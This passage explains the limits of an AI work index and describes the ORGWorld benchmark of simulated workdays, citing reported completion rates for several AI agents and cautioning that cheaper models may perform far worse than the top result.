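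The index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so even a perfect score would leave out important kinds of work. A newer test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent's duties change and it has to follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. A company that read about the best result and bought one of the cheaper models could easily find that it performs much worse.
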